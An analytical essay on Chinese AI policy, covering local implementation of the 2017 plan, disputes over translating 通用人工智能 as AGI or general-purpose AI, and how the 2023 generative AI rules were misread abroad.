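In a 2018 analysis for MacroPolo, Matt Sheehan explained why the plan has no single budget. He argued that AI would work differently from China's high-speed rail network, which many foreigners took as the model, because most of the energy in AI was in private companies. Central officials designed the rail network, spent around $360 billion on it in a decade and had state companies lay 13,670 miles of track. For AI, Beijing issued a "wish list" and left local officials to decide how to achieve it.

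Local officials' main tools were subsidies, government purchases and demonstration projects. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software for tracking people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing set up an 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) AI fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved there. The central government had not ordered these projects. Sheehan made exceptions for chips and military work, where the central government gave much more direct orders.

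Sheehan also wrote that local governments were putting "tens of billions of dollars" into AI at the time. This is hard to reconcile with CSET's estimates for the same year, unless his figure includes the announced size of funds like Nanjing's. Those targets could be very optimistic. Acharya and Arnold cite a fund in Hubei province that aimed to bring in 1 trillion yuan, about a third of the province's annual output, and a Shanghai AI fund that began operating with a tenth of its target.

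Localities duplicate each other's efforts because they all receive the same signal. Oxford Analytica's *China's AI plan lays foundation for long-term strength* predicted that cities would bid against each other for companies and talent, and that many investments would fail. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, a ChinaTalk article based partly on interviews with Chinese investors, reports that much of this has happened. One national scheme was meant to send computing work to western provinces with cheap power, but many of the more than 500 data centers that developers proposed in 2023 and 2024 were elsewhere. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and more than 100 projects are defunct.

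Officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, so a national fund with a horizon of 15 to 20 years gives its money to people who need results much sooner. Many of these officials also require companies to bring investment back to the local economy. The 7.7 trillion yuan in guidance fund capital is the amount investors have committed, and they may not have paid it all in.

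Companies often moved before the planners did. Baidu and Tencent had opened AI research centers in the United States before the 2017 plan came out, as even Pachal's article mentions. When the science ministry named four companies to a national AI team, Sheehan thought the ministry was mostly recognizing work they were already doing.

One popular statistic is that China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. Singer's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) presents this as a result of Chinese policy. But the plan appeared in late July 2017, so it can't have caused the deals made in the first half of that year, though earlier policies might have encouraged them.

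### Which targets China met

By one official-sounding count, China's core AI industry has reached three times its 2025 target and passed its 2030 target five years early. In December 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, estimated that the industry would exceed 1.2 trillion yuan that year, according to Defense Mirror's *China's Core Artificial Intelligence Industry to Touch $170B In 2025* (2025).

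Growth probably doesn't account for all of that margin. The planners set their targets without saying which companies belong to the core industry, so whoever does the counting can decide. The industry's size in 2017 was also uncertain. Laskai put it at about 10 billion yuan, while Ding's remark that the 2020 target meant a tenfold increase implies about 15 billion. To get from either figure to 1.2 trillion in eight years, the industry would have had to grow by an average of more than 70 percent a year. A broader definition seems likely to account for some of that increase, and the counting body belongs to a ministry with an interest in the result. An analyst could also score the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan as met or missed by changing the definition.

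The plan's other goals for 2025 are harder to assess. The goal of having "some" technologies at a world-leading level set a low standard, since the drafters already claimed two in 2017. The generative AI measures partly met the goal of establishing first laws and regulations, but the AI+ opinions of August 2025 still call for officials to advance AI legislation. Sheehan expected this pattern, because subsidies and government purchases can enlarge a market for technology that already works but are much less certain to produce scientific breakthroughs.

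Even when everyone agrees that China has met a target, that doesn't show the plan worked. ChatGPT's release, which nobody could have planned for in 2017, set off a rush to build language models in China, and by mid-2023 the country had at least 130 of them.

### The 70 and 90 percent targets

The AI+ opinions of 2025 have a similar problem with measurement. In CSET's English translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70 percent by 2027, and their "adoption rate" 90 percent by 2030. The Chinese text uses one term, 普及率, for both, so the change of wording in English does not signal a change of measure.

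It is unclear whether the percentages refer to people, households, companies or devices sold. The State Council lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables among the devices it wants to promote. If owning one phone with an AI assistant counts, the normal replacement of old phones might be almost enough to reach 90 percent. If most companies have to run AI agents in their daily work, it would be a huge change. Because officials can choose the measure later, they are unlikely to miss the targets, and it will be hard to tell what meeting them means.

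Singer doubted the AI+ effort mainly because venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and the second quarter's $4.7 billion was the lowest in a decade. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the state had taken over much of the investing that private investors used to do. State-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new money going into Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to Wang's ChinaTalk article. In January 2025, two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) AI fund.

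Treating the targets as empty would also be a misreading. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) history of Chinese AI regulation describes 2017 to early 2020 as a time of "substantial resource investment". Oxford Analytica likewise expected that the local funds would often fall short of the announced sums but still be very significant.

Humanoid robots are an example of how a signal from the central government can draw in local governments and investors. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that called them a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon wrote their own action plans and set up funds. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups in robotics and other "embodied" AI raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in 610 funding rounds, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. Many will probably fail. In electric cars,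 about 400 of some 500 new ventures had closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020, but the survivors include companies that now compete worldwide, so the failures alone were a poor guide to the strength of the industry.

The government also backed the AI+ targets with money. Three days after the State Council published them on 26 August 2025, Zhang Kailin, an official at the national planning agency, promised more investment in major AI projects. China Daily (2025) reported that the money would come partly from the central budget and special local government bonds. Zhang also said the government would keep issuing "AI vouchers", which lower the cost of computing power for companies.

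## Does Chinese policy aim at AGI? The dispute over one term

Chinese officials can pay for data centers and robots without agreeing on the technology's end goal. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing is aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks. A commission that advises Congress has called for an American program to reach AGI first. Specialists are divided enough over Beijing's aim that ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the issue as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic".

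Much of the dispute is about one Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which some specialists translate as "AGI" and others as "general-purpose AI". A policy document that uses the term looks like part of a race to build AGI under the first translation, but under the second it may be about chatbots that millions of people already use.

### A match for "AGI"

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 began as a counterpart to the English "AGI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, gave its history in an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who later spent years in China, popularized "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue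 "GAI".

Wang's word order leaves room for another meaning. In "artificial general intelligence", "general" describes the intelligence, but in Chinese, 通用 (general) comes first and can describe the whole of 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). 通用 is also the ordinary word for things with many uses, as in 通用计算机, a general-purpose computer. A reader who has never heard of Wang could easily take the term to mean AI with many uses. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* says in a footnote that the choice between "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence" depends on context.

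Hannas and Chang consider the dispute settled. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term. They conclude that both countries are "talking the same endgame".

Ben Murphy, translation manager at the same center, has backed the opposite choice. Murphy edited CSET's translation of *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025), an interview with a prominent AI scientist. The translation uses "general purpose AI" because, according to a translator's note, Chinese writers usually use the Chinese term to mean "a broadly capable form of AI" and not AI that resembles human cognition. For a fuller discussion, the note refers readers to a 2022 study by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues.

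Some Chinese usage clearly supports the note. In June 2024 the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2024) gave large models as the leading example of 通用人工智能. CCID (2025), a state research institute, used sales figures for large language models to describe the current state of the 通用人工智能 "industry". AGI does not exist yet and so has no sales, which means the institute must have been referring to models already on the market.

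These examples do not quite refute Hannas and Chang, because Chinese writers may use "AGI" as loosely as the Chinese term. But if so, "AGI" in parentheses is no clearer than the Chinese before it, and adding it is weak evidence of anyone's ultimate goal.

The interview itself is a bad fit for the note. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, identify for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values instead of being passively driven by data. Zhu also wants it to have a range of expression equivalent to a human's. This definition is demanding even by the standards of English-language writing on AGI, yet the translation calls such a system "general purpose AI", which makes Zhu's goal sound more modest. The translators also put the word "race" in the headline, where the Chinese has only 竞争 (competition).

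### The term in policy documents

Context therefore has to decide each case. These are the main uses in Chinese policy, translated both ways:

| Date | Document | Chinese | As "general-purpose AI" | As "AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The 2017 plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Data-driven mathematical models and theories of general-purpose AI | Data-driven mathematical models and theories of AGI |
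| April 2023 | Politburo readout | 重视通用人工智能发展 | Attach importance to developing general-purpose AI | Attach importance to developing AGI |
| May 2023 | Beijing city measures | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | Explore new paths to general-purpose AI | Explore new paths to AGI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore development paths for general-purpose AI | Explore development paths for AGI |

The 2017 phrase is one item in a list of research topics. The analyst Kyle Chan describes it as mentioned "once in passing" in his essay *Does China care about AGI?* (High Capacity newsletter, 2026). Even if "AGI" is the right translation, the drafters were asking scientists for mathematical research and did not make building AGI one of the plan's goals.

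Johnson attaches much more importance to it in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 paper from the Jamestown Foundation. According to Johnson, the 2017 plan established "generalizable intelligence" as a core research target. Johnson's evidence includes a passage calling for AI with 强泛化能力, a strong ability to generalize. But in machine learning, generalizing ordinarily means performing well on examples that were not in the training data, as a good spam filter does.

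Johnson also contradicts the paper's own evidence. After quoting 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan, Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. This matters because Johnson describes AGI as moving from an unspoken objective to an explicit one, and an explicit mention at the start contradicts that account.

CSET's 2022 study *China's Advanced AI Research*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, goes further with another phrase from the 2017 plan, 先发优势 ("first-mover advantage"). It argues that in AI such an advantage implies an ever-widening gap between the leader and everyone else, because AI may be able to build better versions of itself. Some AI researchers do expect that to happen, but nothing in the phrase suggests that the plan's drafters did.

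The April 2023 readout came five months after ChatGPT's release. According to Chan, an article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, later clarified that the Politburo meant general AI as opposed to specialized AI (专用人工智能), which can do only particular tasks. The article does make that contrast, but the passage Chan quotes also calls general AI 强人工智能, or "strong AI", a term that usually refers to AI with human-level intelligence. The newspaper adds that such a system can 像人一样举一反三, or work out many cases from one, as a person does.

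The example that follows is less demanding. It describes a general AI that takes in text, images and speech, and uses what it has learned to solve new problems creatively. Many models on sale in 2026 arguably meet that description. The People's Daily definition therefore falls between AI with many uses and AI that beats people at nearly everything, and it only partly supports Chan.

Beijing's city government used the term in the title of its 2023 measures, 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施 (several measures to promote the innovative development of 通用人工智能 in Beijing). Chan finds that this use "hardly differs from discussions of regular AI". Johnson calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Each is right about part of the document. Most of it covers sharing computing power, opening up training data, improving large models and applying AI in medicine, finance and driving.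 Another part covers finding new paths to 通用人工智能 through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. City officials would hardly need new paths to the large models they were already supporting, so they seem to have used one term both for the whole industry and for something nobody had built.

Other local uses fit the milder translation better. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a 通用人工智能 contest that attracted more than 120 companies, and Anhui province co-hosted one with more than 300 teams. Johnson cites both as signs that AGI was spreading through local policy. But they were contests in "innovation and application", and companies can only apply technology they already have. Anhui also offered subsidies to winning projects that moved to the province.

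By 2025, Johnson was citing documents that do not use the term AGI as evidence of AGI ambitions. At a meeting that June, the industry ministry called for both 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) and 行业专用大模型 (large models for particular industries). Johnson concludes that officials had written AGI into national industrial strategy. Chan points out that the AI+ opinions make no direct reference to AGI, and the passages Johnson quotes from them do not contain the term. Johnson nevertheless argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", largely because of its targets for smart devices and AI agents. Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term either, but Johnson believes that it "presupposed" AGI ambitions. If a document can be evidence of AGI ambitions whether or not it uses the term, no Chinese AI policy could count against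 Johnson's reading.

### One clause in the five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan is the best test of the two readings because it is a recent, high-ranking policy document. Its section on algorithms encourages work on AI that combines text with images and sound, on agents, on embodied AI and on swarms, in a sentence that ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Paul Triolo translates this clause as a call to explore "artificial general intelligence", while the writer Johanna Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose AI". Euclera's full English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, renders it as "pathways towards general AI".

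Costigan argues that "general" in the Chinese term describes what people use the AI for, whereas American definitions of AGI emphasize human-like intelligence. The plan's next sentence offers some support for this reading. In it, the drafters call for 通用 large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models (行业专用模型) to develop in step. Here 通用 plainly means "general-purpose", because it is contrasted with "industry-specific".

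The verbs in these two sentences suggest otherwise. The drafters want to promote (推动) general-purpose models, which exist, but only to explore (探索) paths for 通用人工智能. They would have no reason to look for a path to a technology that already exists, so they probably had in mind something more general than today's models, without committing themselves to human-level AI. Although Costigan chose "general-purpose", Costigan's own analysis comes close to this reading, since it treats the clause as Beijing's acknowledgment that AGI is worth pursuing.

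Costigan also says the clause is the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but there is another candidate elsewhere in the plan, in a list of frontier science projects. The list's brain science entry includes, in Euclera's translation, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". This sounds more like human cognition than anything in the AI entry, which covers chips, software, model design and research on how models reach decisions. However, it is a single item at the end of an entry mostly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases.

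In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer calls the clause on paths the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is true only if the same term meant something else in 2017. Schaefer is more persuasive on the verb "explore". Officials may have chosen it because they doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to more general AI, or because they do not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

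The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" on chips, but its clause on 通用人工智能 sets no target date or budget. The plan mentions AI 52 times, according to a count by the economist Martin Chorzempa for DigiChina. The 2026 government work report, which sets priorities for that year alone, does not mention AGI. A forum post based on a machine translation was titled "China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan", which is true only in the narrowest sense.

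The clause is short, but it can still have consequences because laboratories can now quote it when they apply for funding. It is good evidence that Beijing wants research on more general AI to continue, but not that it has made AGI a top priority.

### Founders and state laboratories

The heads of China's leading AI companies are much less guarded. Chan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said the company exists to find out what AGI ultimately is. In the fall of 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spent 25 minutes describing a path to AGI and then to a superintelligence that improves itself. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a conference called AGI-Next in Beijing in January 2026, where researchers from Alibaba,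 Tencent and Moonshot also spoke.

Liang, Zhang and Wu all write or say "AGI" in Latin letters in the Chinese that Chan quotes. Chinese speakers can easily use the abbreviation to show that they mean what Silicon Valley means, but it does not appear in any of the four policy phrases.

Johnson and Chan both infer the government's views from people who were not speaking for it. Johnson quotes Wu, a company executive, as calling AGI a certainty and takes this as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". In the fuller passage that Chan quotes, Wu says that AGI is a certainty 在行业看来, in the eyes of the industry. Chan's conclusion is more reassuring. It explains Beijing's calm partly by a belief that China can quickly catch up even if the United States reaches AGI first. But the two people quoted for this, Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu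 and another speaker at AGI-Next, Yang Qiang, were not speaking for the government.

Still, the companies' goals matter because these companies build most of China's leading models. They are also hiring people who have done the same work in the United States. CNBC's *China may move toward US path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reports that ByteDance recruited a vice president of research from Google DeepMind to head its own research and that Alibaba reportedly hired another DeepMind researcher. When the state subsidizes electricity or computing power for such companies, it helps them toward AGI whether or not officials believe in it, so China could reach AGI without having a policy of doing so.

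Government-backed laboratories are better evidence for the AGI reading. Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020, has support from the city and the science and education ministries. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* calls it "unique among Chinese AI labs" in having AGI as its sole mission. In statements to state bodies, Zhu has compared the project to "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

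In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for 通用人工智能, according to BIGAI's brochure. BIGAI also runs a training program with the education ministry's support. In 2024 it unveiled Tong Tong, a digital little girl that the brochure describes as the world's first general intelligent agent. Beijing's city government included Tong Tong in its annual work report.

So parts of the Chinese state are knowingly paying for AGI research, and "general-purpose AI" would be a poor description of it. But BIGAI has chosen not to pursue the very large language models that most companies rely on, as CSET has also reported. In the January 2025 interview with Yuan, Zhu complained that Chinese AI depended on a "Western model", that companies had wasted money on imitative products, and that the country needed a new way of organizing the work. These complaints suggest that Beijing had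 not made BIGAI's approach its national strategy.

Chan treats Beijing's emphasis on putting AI to work in factories and hospitals as a sign that officials are not focused on AGI, while Johnson reasonably argues that deployment and frontier research reinforce each other. Some people in China think deployment is the route to AGI. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng describes giving a model "hands and feet" so that it can act in the world, learn from the results and improve. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* likewise presents the city's practice of exposing AI to real-world problems as a step toward general AI. But a mayor can want robots in local factories for many reasons unrelated to AGI, so their presence there isn't evidence for either side.

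### What a sprint would look like

Chan proposes judging Beijing by its actions and, in February 2026, named three that would be different if Beijing were racing to AGI. Some of the evidence about those three actions has since changed.

The first is chip imports. Beijing was allowing companies to import some of Nvidia's H200 chips while protecting the market for Chinese chips. A government in a hurry would have let them buy as many H200s as they could get. Officials do care about computing power, since GovAI found them worried about a shortage years earlier. The shortage has continued. In July 2026, after China's main AI conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) described computing power as a real constraint for which companies had found real workarounds. Accepting a shortage to protect a domestic industry suggests that officials think they have time.

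On control of computing power, Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over data centers from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. China is building a national computing network, but the head of its National Data Administration has described this as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered resources. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer agrees that the aim is to send work to underused data centers and adds that the new five-year plan gives central officials more say over where new ones go. The plan also calls for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. If the $295 billion data-center plan goes ahead, state-owned companies would run most of that network. Beijing is getting more involved than Chan's account suggests, although none of this takes computers away from private companies.

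Open models are the indicator most in doubt. Chan expected a government racing to AGI to make companies keep their best models to themselves, whereas Beijing was promoting models that anyone can download. At the July conference Xi again praised open source, and the heads of Chinese labs told the Asia Society that they were under no pressure to stop releasing their models. But by then there were public reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of advanced Chinese models. Chorzempa had already noted that nothing in the five-year plan would stop a company like Alibaba from keeping its models closed. Restrictions would count against Chan's view, though Beijing might also impose them for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse.

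These indicators test whether Beijing is racing to build AGI, which is a narrower question than whether it wants AGI. A government that expected AGI in fifteen years might well develop its own chips, fix its idle data centers and let companies share their models in the meantime. Chan reports that Chinese technology leaders give longer timelines than American ones, and that a senior DeepSeek researcher spoke of AI taking over human work in 10 to 20 years. Chan's evidence is therefore strong against an all-out, state-run race but has little bearing on whether Beijing is making a patient effort. Johnson argues that Beijing is making something closer to a patient effort, but does not name any action by Beijing that would count against this view.

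Chan also argues that Beijing sees AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than a break in human history. Arcesati partly disagrees, writing in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, that Beijing sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology". The AI+ opinions predict that AI will bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, such changes separate one stage of history from the next. Party documents often use phrases like these, so the wording may not mean much here. Even if officials do believe that AI will transform society, they may not believe that it will match people at every mental task.

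### Defense work

All of this evidence comes from documents and actions that Beijing lets outsiders see. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI, but acknowledged that he could not see into the defense sector, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. That post presents an article from the Chinese army's newspaper about how AGI could change war. The article shows that military writers are thinking about AGI, but it does not show that China has an AGI weapons program.

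The military parts of the 15th Five-Year Plan are no more conclusive about whether China is aiming at AGI. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that the plan gives priority to the army's shift to "intelligentized" warfare, with more AI and unmanned systems. An army can do all of that with specialized AI, without AGI.

Chan doubts that Beijing is hiding an AGI program, partly because officials and companies use the term so openly. This argument is reasonable for civilian research, but a military laboratory would not need to use the term in public, and CSET found almost no data on military AI spending. Foreign governments might notice a program on the scale of the largest American labs, because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. A few hundred researchers using borrowed computing power would be much harder to find, no matter how analysts translate 通用人工智能.

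## How the generative AI rules were misread as a chokehold and as a model of safety

Unlike the plans discussed so far, the generative AI measures bind companies, and regulators can suspend the services of those that break them. Some foreign readers thought Beijing was stifling its own chatbot industry, while others thought it was showing the West how to control dangerous AI. Both sides drew much of their evidence from the April 2023 draft, which never took effect.

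The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the draft generative AI rules on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It announced the final measures on 13 July, and they came into force on 15 August. Six other agencies signed them, including the ministries for science and industry and the national planning agency. Sun and Zeng compared the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and they think many of the changes came from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from research institutes close to the industry ministry.

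### What changed between April and July

An English text of the draft, with the Chinese below it, is in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). For the final version, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces a translation by China Law Translate. The main differences are:

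| Subject | April draft | Final measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) | Softened |
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve data in these respects (Art. 7) | Softened |
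| Copyright and personal data in training | No infringing content; consent or another legal basis for personal data (Art. 7) | Much the same (Art. 7) | Kept |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt if the public has no access (Art. 2) | Exempted |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | For services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people (Art. 17) | Narrowed |
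| Core socialist values | Output must reflect them (Art. 4) | Providers and users must uphold them (Art. 4) | Kept and extended |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it (Art. 14) | Deadline dropped, reporting added |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden (Art. 11) | No mention | Dropped |
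| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty (Art. 20) | None beyond those in other laws (Art. 21) | Dropped |

The change to the accuracy rule mattered most to developers. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so no developer can guarantee that everything it writes is true. Under the draft, a company would have broken the rules each time its chatbot got a date wrong, however carefully the company had tested it, but the final measures require only a proper effort. The drafters made this change in response to criticism, according to *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, a commentary by the law firm Zhong Lun. Regulators kept a good deal of discretion, since they still decide which efforts count as "effective".

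The exemption for research may have been a smaller concession than it looked. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum from April 2023, Helen Toner of CSET was puzzled that the draft applied to "research, development, and use" when its other articles dealt only with service providers. Her confusion comes at least partly from the translation, which she had helped produce. The Chinese reads 研发、利用生成式人工智能产品，面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的，适用本办法. The natural reading is a single condition: the rules apply to anyone who develops or uses generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. DigiChina's version puts an "and" in the middle, which makes research a separate activity that the rules would cover on its own.

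The draft's wording was unclear enough that two lawyers in the same forum, Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, could not tell whether "the public" included business customers. The final text exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* describes this as freeing all such uses "from scrutiny". That overstates the exemption because, as Sun and Zeng point out, China's earlier rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms still cover services for businesses.

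MERICS is right that few CAC rules have changed so much between draft and final version, but its headline is misleading because the CAC relaxed very little of its censorship. The final measures keep the duty to uphold socialist values and the bans on inciting subversion or separatism, and they add a ban on harming the nation's image. Rogier Creemers noted in the DigiChina forum that the CAC had been issuing very similar rules for all kinds of online content since 2014.

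The fines were never a serious threat to large companies. The maximum was 100,000 yuan, or $13,824, according to an AFP report (Teng, 2023). Regulators kept the power to suspend a service, which would hurt Baidu or Alibaba far more.

The final version is stricter in a few places. In the English translation, companies under inspection must explain their data and algorithms and provide "necessary" technical and data support, and inspectors would have to decide how much is necessary. This does not quite support Sun and Zeng's claim that companies must now hand over their actual training data and algorithms, where the draft asked only for descriptions. Another new article lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

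### Reading the draft as a chokehold

Meyer's (2023) Fortune column, *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, appeared the day the draft came out. It said that the authorities were "already cracking down" and that China was "implementing its own self-limitations", but did not mention that the text was a draft open for comment. Meyer found it hard to see how the measures would not "seriously hold back" companies like Alibaba and SenseTime. That prediction would have been reasonable if the rules had taken effect as written and regulators had enforced them literally, but Meyer was mistaken about the document's status.

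Elon Musk and others had just called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, and Eric Schmidt had objected that a pause would only help China. Meyer answered that China was now slowing itself down, which weakened the objection. Meyer's pessimism about China's AI companies and reassurance about the arms race both relied on rules that did not yet exist.

An interviewer for the magazine Asterisk made the same mistake that June, telling Jeffrey Ding that China had "released a new set of regulations" and that many people were discussing how it could "cripple Chinese labs". In the interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding replied that these were draft regulations and that Chinese drafts often become milder, as one on data storage had a few years before. The final measures came out about a month later.

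Other writers knew that the text was a draft but still drew large conclusions from it. Three days after its release, Irene Zhang (2023) wrote in the ChinaTalk article *China's New AI Regulations* that the Party put control of information ahead of innovation, and that this "may dramatically hinder" Chinese language models. A Carnegie Endowment (2023) commentary from May noted that many Americans regarded any effort to constrain AI as a strategic blunder, and inferred from the proposed rules that China did not share this view. But the rules had been drafted by the CAC, whose main job is policing the internet. Once the ministries responsible for industry and economic planning had signed on, the most burdensome requirements were gone. The draft was therefore much better evidence of the CAC's aims than of Beijing's.

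The reading of the rules as a chokehold persisted after regulators revised the draft. *A Red Flag*, a note published by Harvard's law and technology journal, argues that the measures in force since August 2023 were a cautious decision to "decelerate" generative AI in China. But under the final text, the state is to encourage innovation, share computing power and open up public data for training. These clauses alone prove little, because officials sometimes write such things without meaning them. The stronger evidence is that the government deleted the two requirements that developers could not meet, which it would have had no reason to do if it were trying to slow them down.

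By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had completed their filings and reportedly received approval to offer generative AI to the public. Sun and Zeng, who cite this figure, infer that the companies had probably passed security assessments too. The figure does not show how many others were still waiting or how much the delay had harmed them. But regulators who wanted to keep chatbots from the public would not have approved eleven companies so quickly.

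Regulation has not slowed the industry since then either. In DigiChina's March 2026 forum on the five-year plan, the law professor Angela Zhang wrote that the permissive approach behind the early growth of China's internet companies "has now been applied to generative AI". This light treatment of chatbots may not last. Zhang warned that regulators who wait for problems to appear can then intervene abruptly and frighten investors, as they did in an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

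The political controls do burden companies. Ding expected this to continue even if the data rules became milder, because companies would have to filter a chatbot's answers as well as train it to avoid forbidden subjects. Paul Triolo pointed out in April 2023 that China's keyword-based censorship would not work on a system that writes a new answer each time. It would have been more accurate to read the measures as allowing companies to build chatbots but requiring expensive censorship.

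According to AGORA's summary, the final measures require providers "to ensure content accuracy", which is close to a clause that the drafters deleted from the draft. The summary is machine-generated and carries a warning that no editor has reviewed it. The correct wording is in Article 4, a few paragraphs further down the same page.

### Reading the rules as a model of safety

On 14 July 2023, the day after the CAC announced the final measures, Fortune published a much more admiring article, *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I* (Confino, 2023). It covered rules for every chatbot available to the Chinese public. The headline is partly fair, because other governments could copy the labels for AI-generated images, the complaint procedures and the bans on discrimination. But no democracy could adopt the requirement that chatbots uphold socialist values, which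 is central to the measures.

The claim that China regulates AI more strictly than the West became an argument for slowing AI down. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most powerful systems, still told readers in April 2026 that China has "stricter AI regulations than virtually any other country". According to its *FAQ*, China did not allow chatbots, or training on internet data, until September 2023.

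The part about chatbots has some basis. In April 2023, people who wanted to try Baidu's Ernie Bot had to apply for a test account, and the first reported approvals for public services came around the start of September. The part about training data is wrong. The draft set conditions for such data but did not ban data from the internet, and it never took effect. Chinese laboratories had been building large language models for years by then, and Ding had helped review 26 of them from 2020 to 2022. Developers of such models typically collect huge amounts of text from the web.

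PauseAI also says that China was the only country to mention a pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI. This probably refers to Ambassador Zhang Jun's July 2023 speech, which called for ensuring that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang was asking for the ability to stop AI in an emergency, which is a safety measure but is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible until then.

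Whether China's AI rules are stricter than Western ones depends on the risk. In August 2023, Angela Zhang told AFP that Chinese legislation was less strict than the European Union's but stricter than that of the United States. In the same report, Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School said that many of the draft's strictest controls had given way to promoting development. But China is plainly stricter than either about political speech, and it requires many public chatbots to pass an assessment before release. Sheehan's July 2023 paper was introduced with the line "Beijing is leading the way in AI regulation". That was true in the sense that Beijing regulated early, which is different from regulating strictly.

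China's rules are weakest on the risks that worry PauseAI most. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese AI regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. They recommend that Beijing require developers to test for catastrophic risks and decide in advance what they will do if a model proves dangerous. California has required large developers to publish such plans since January 2026.

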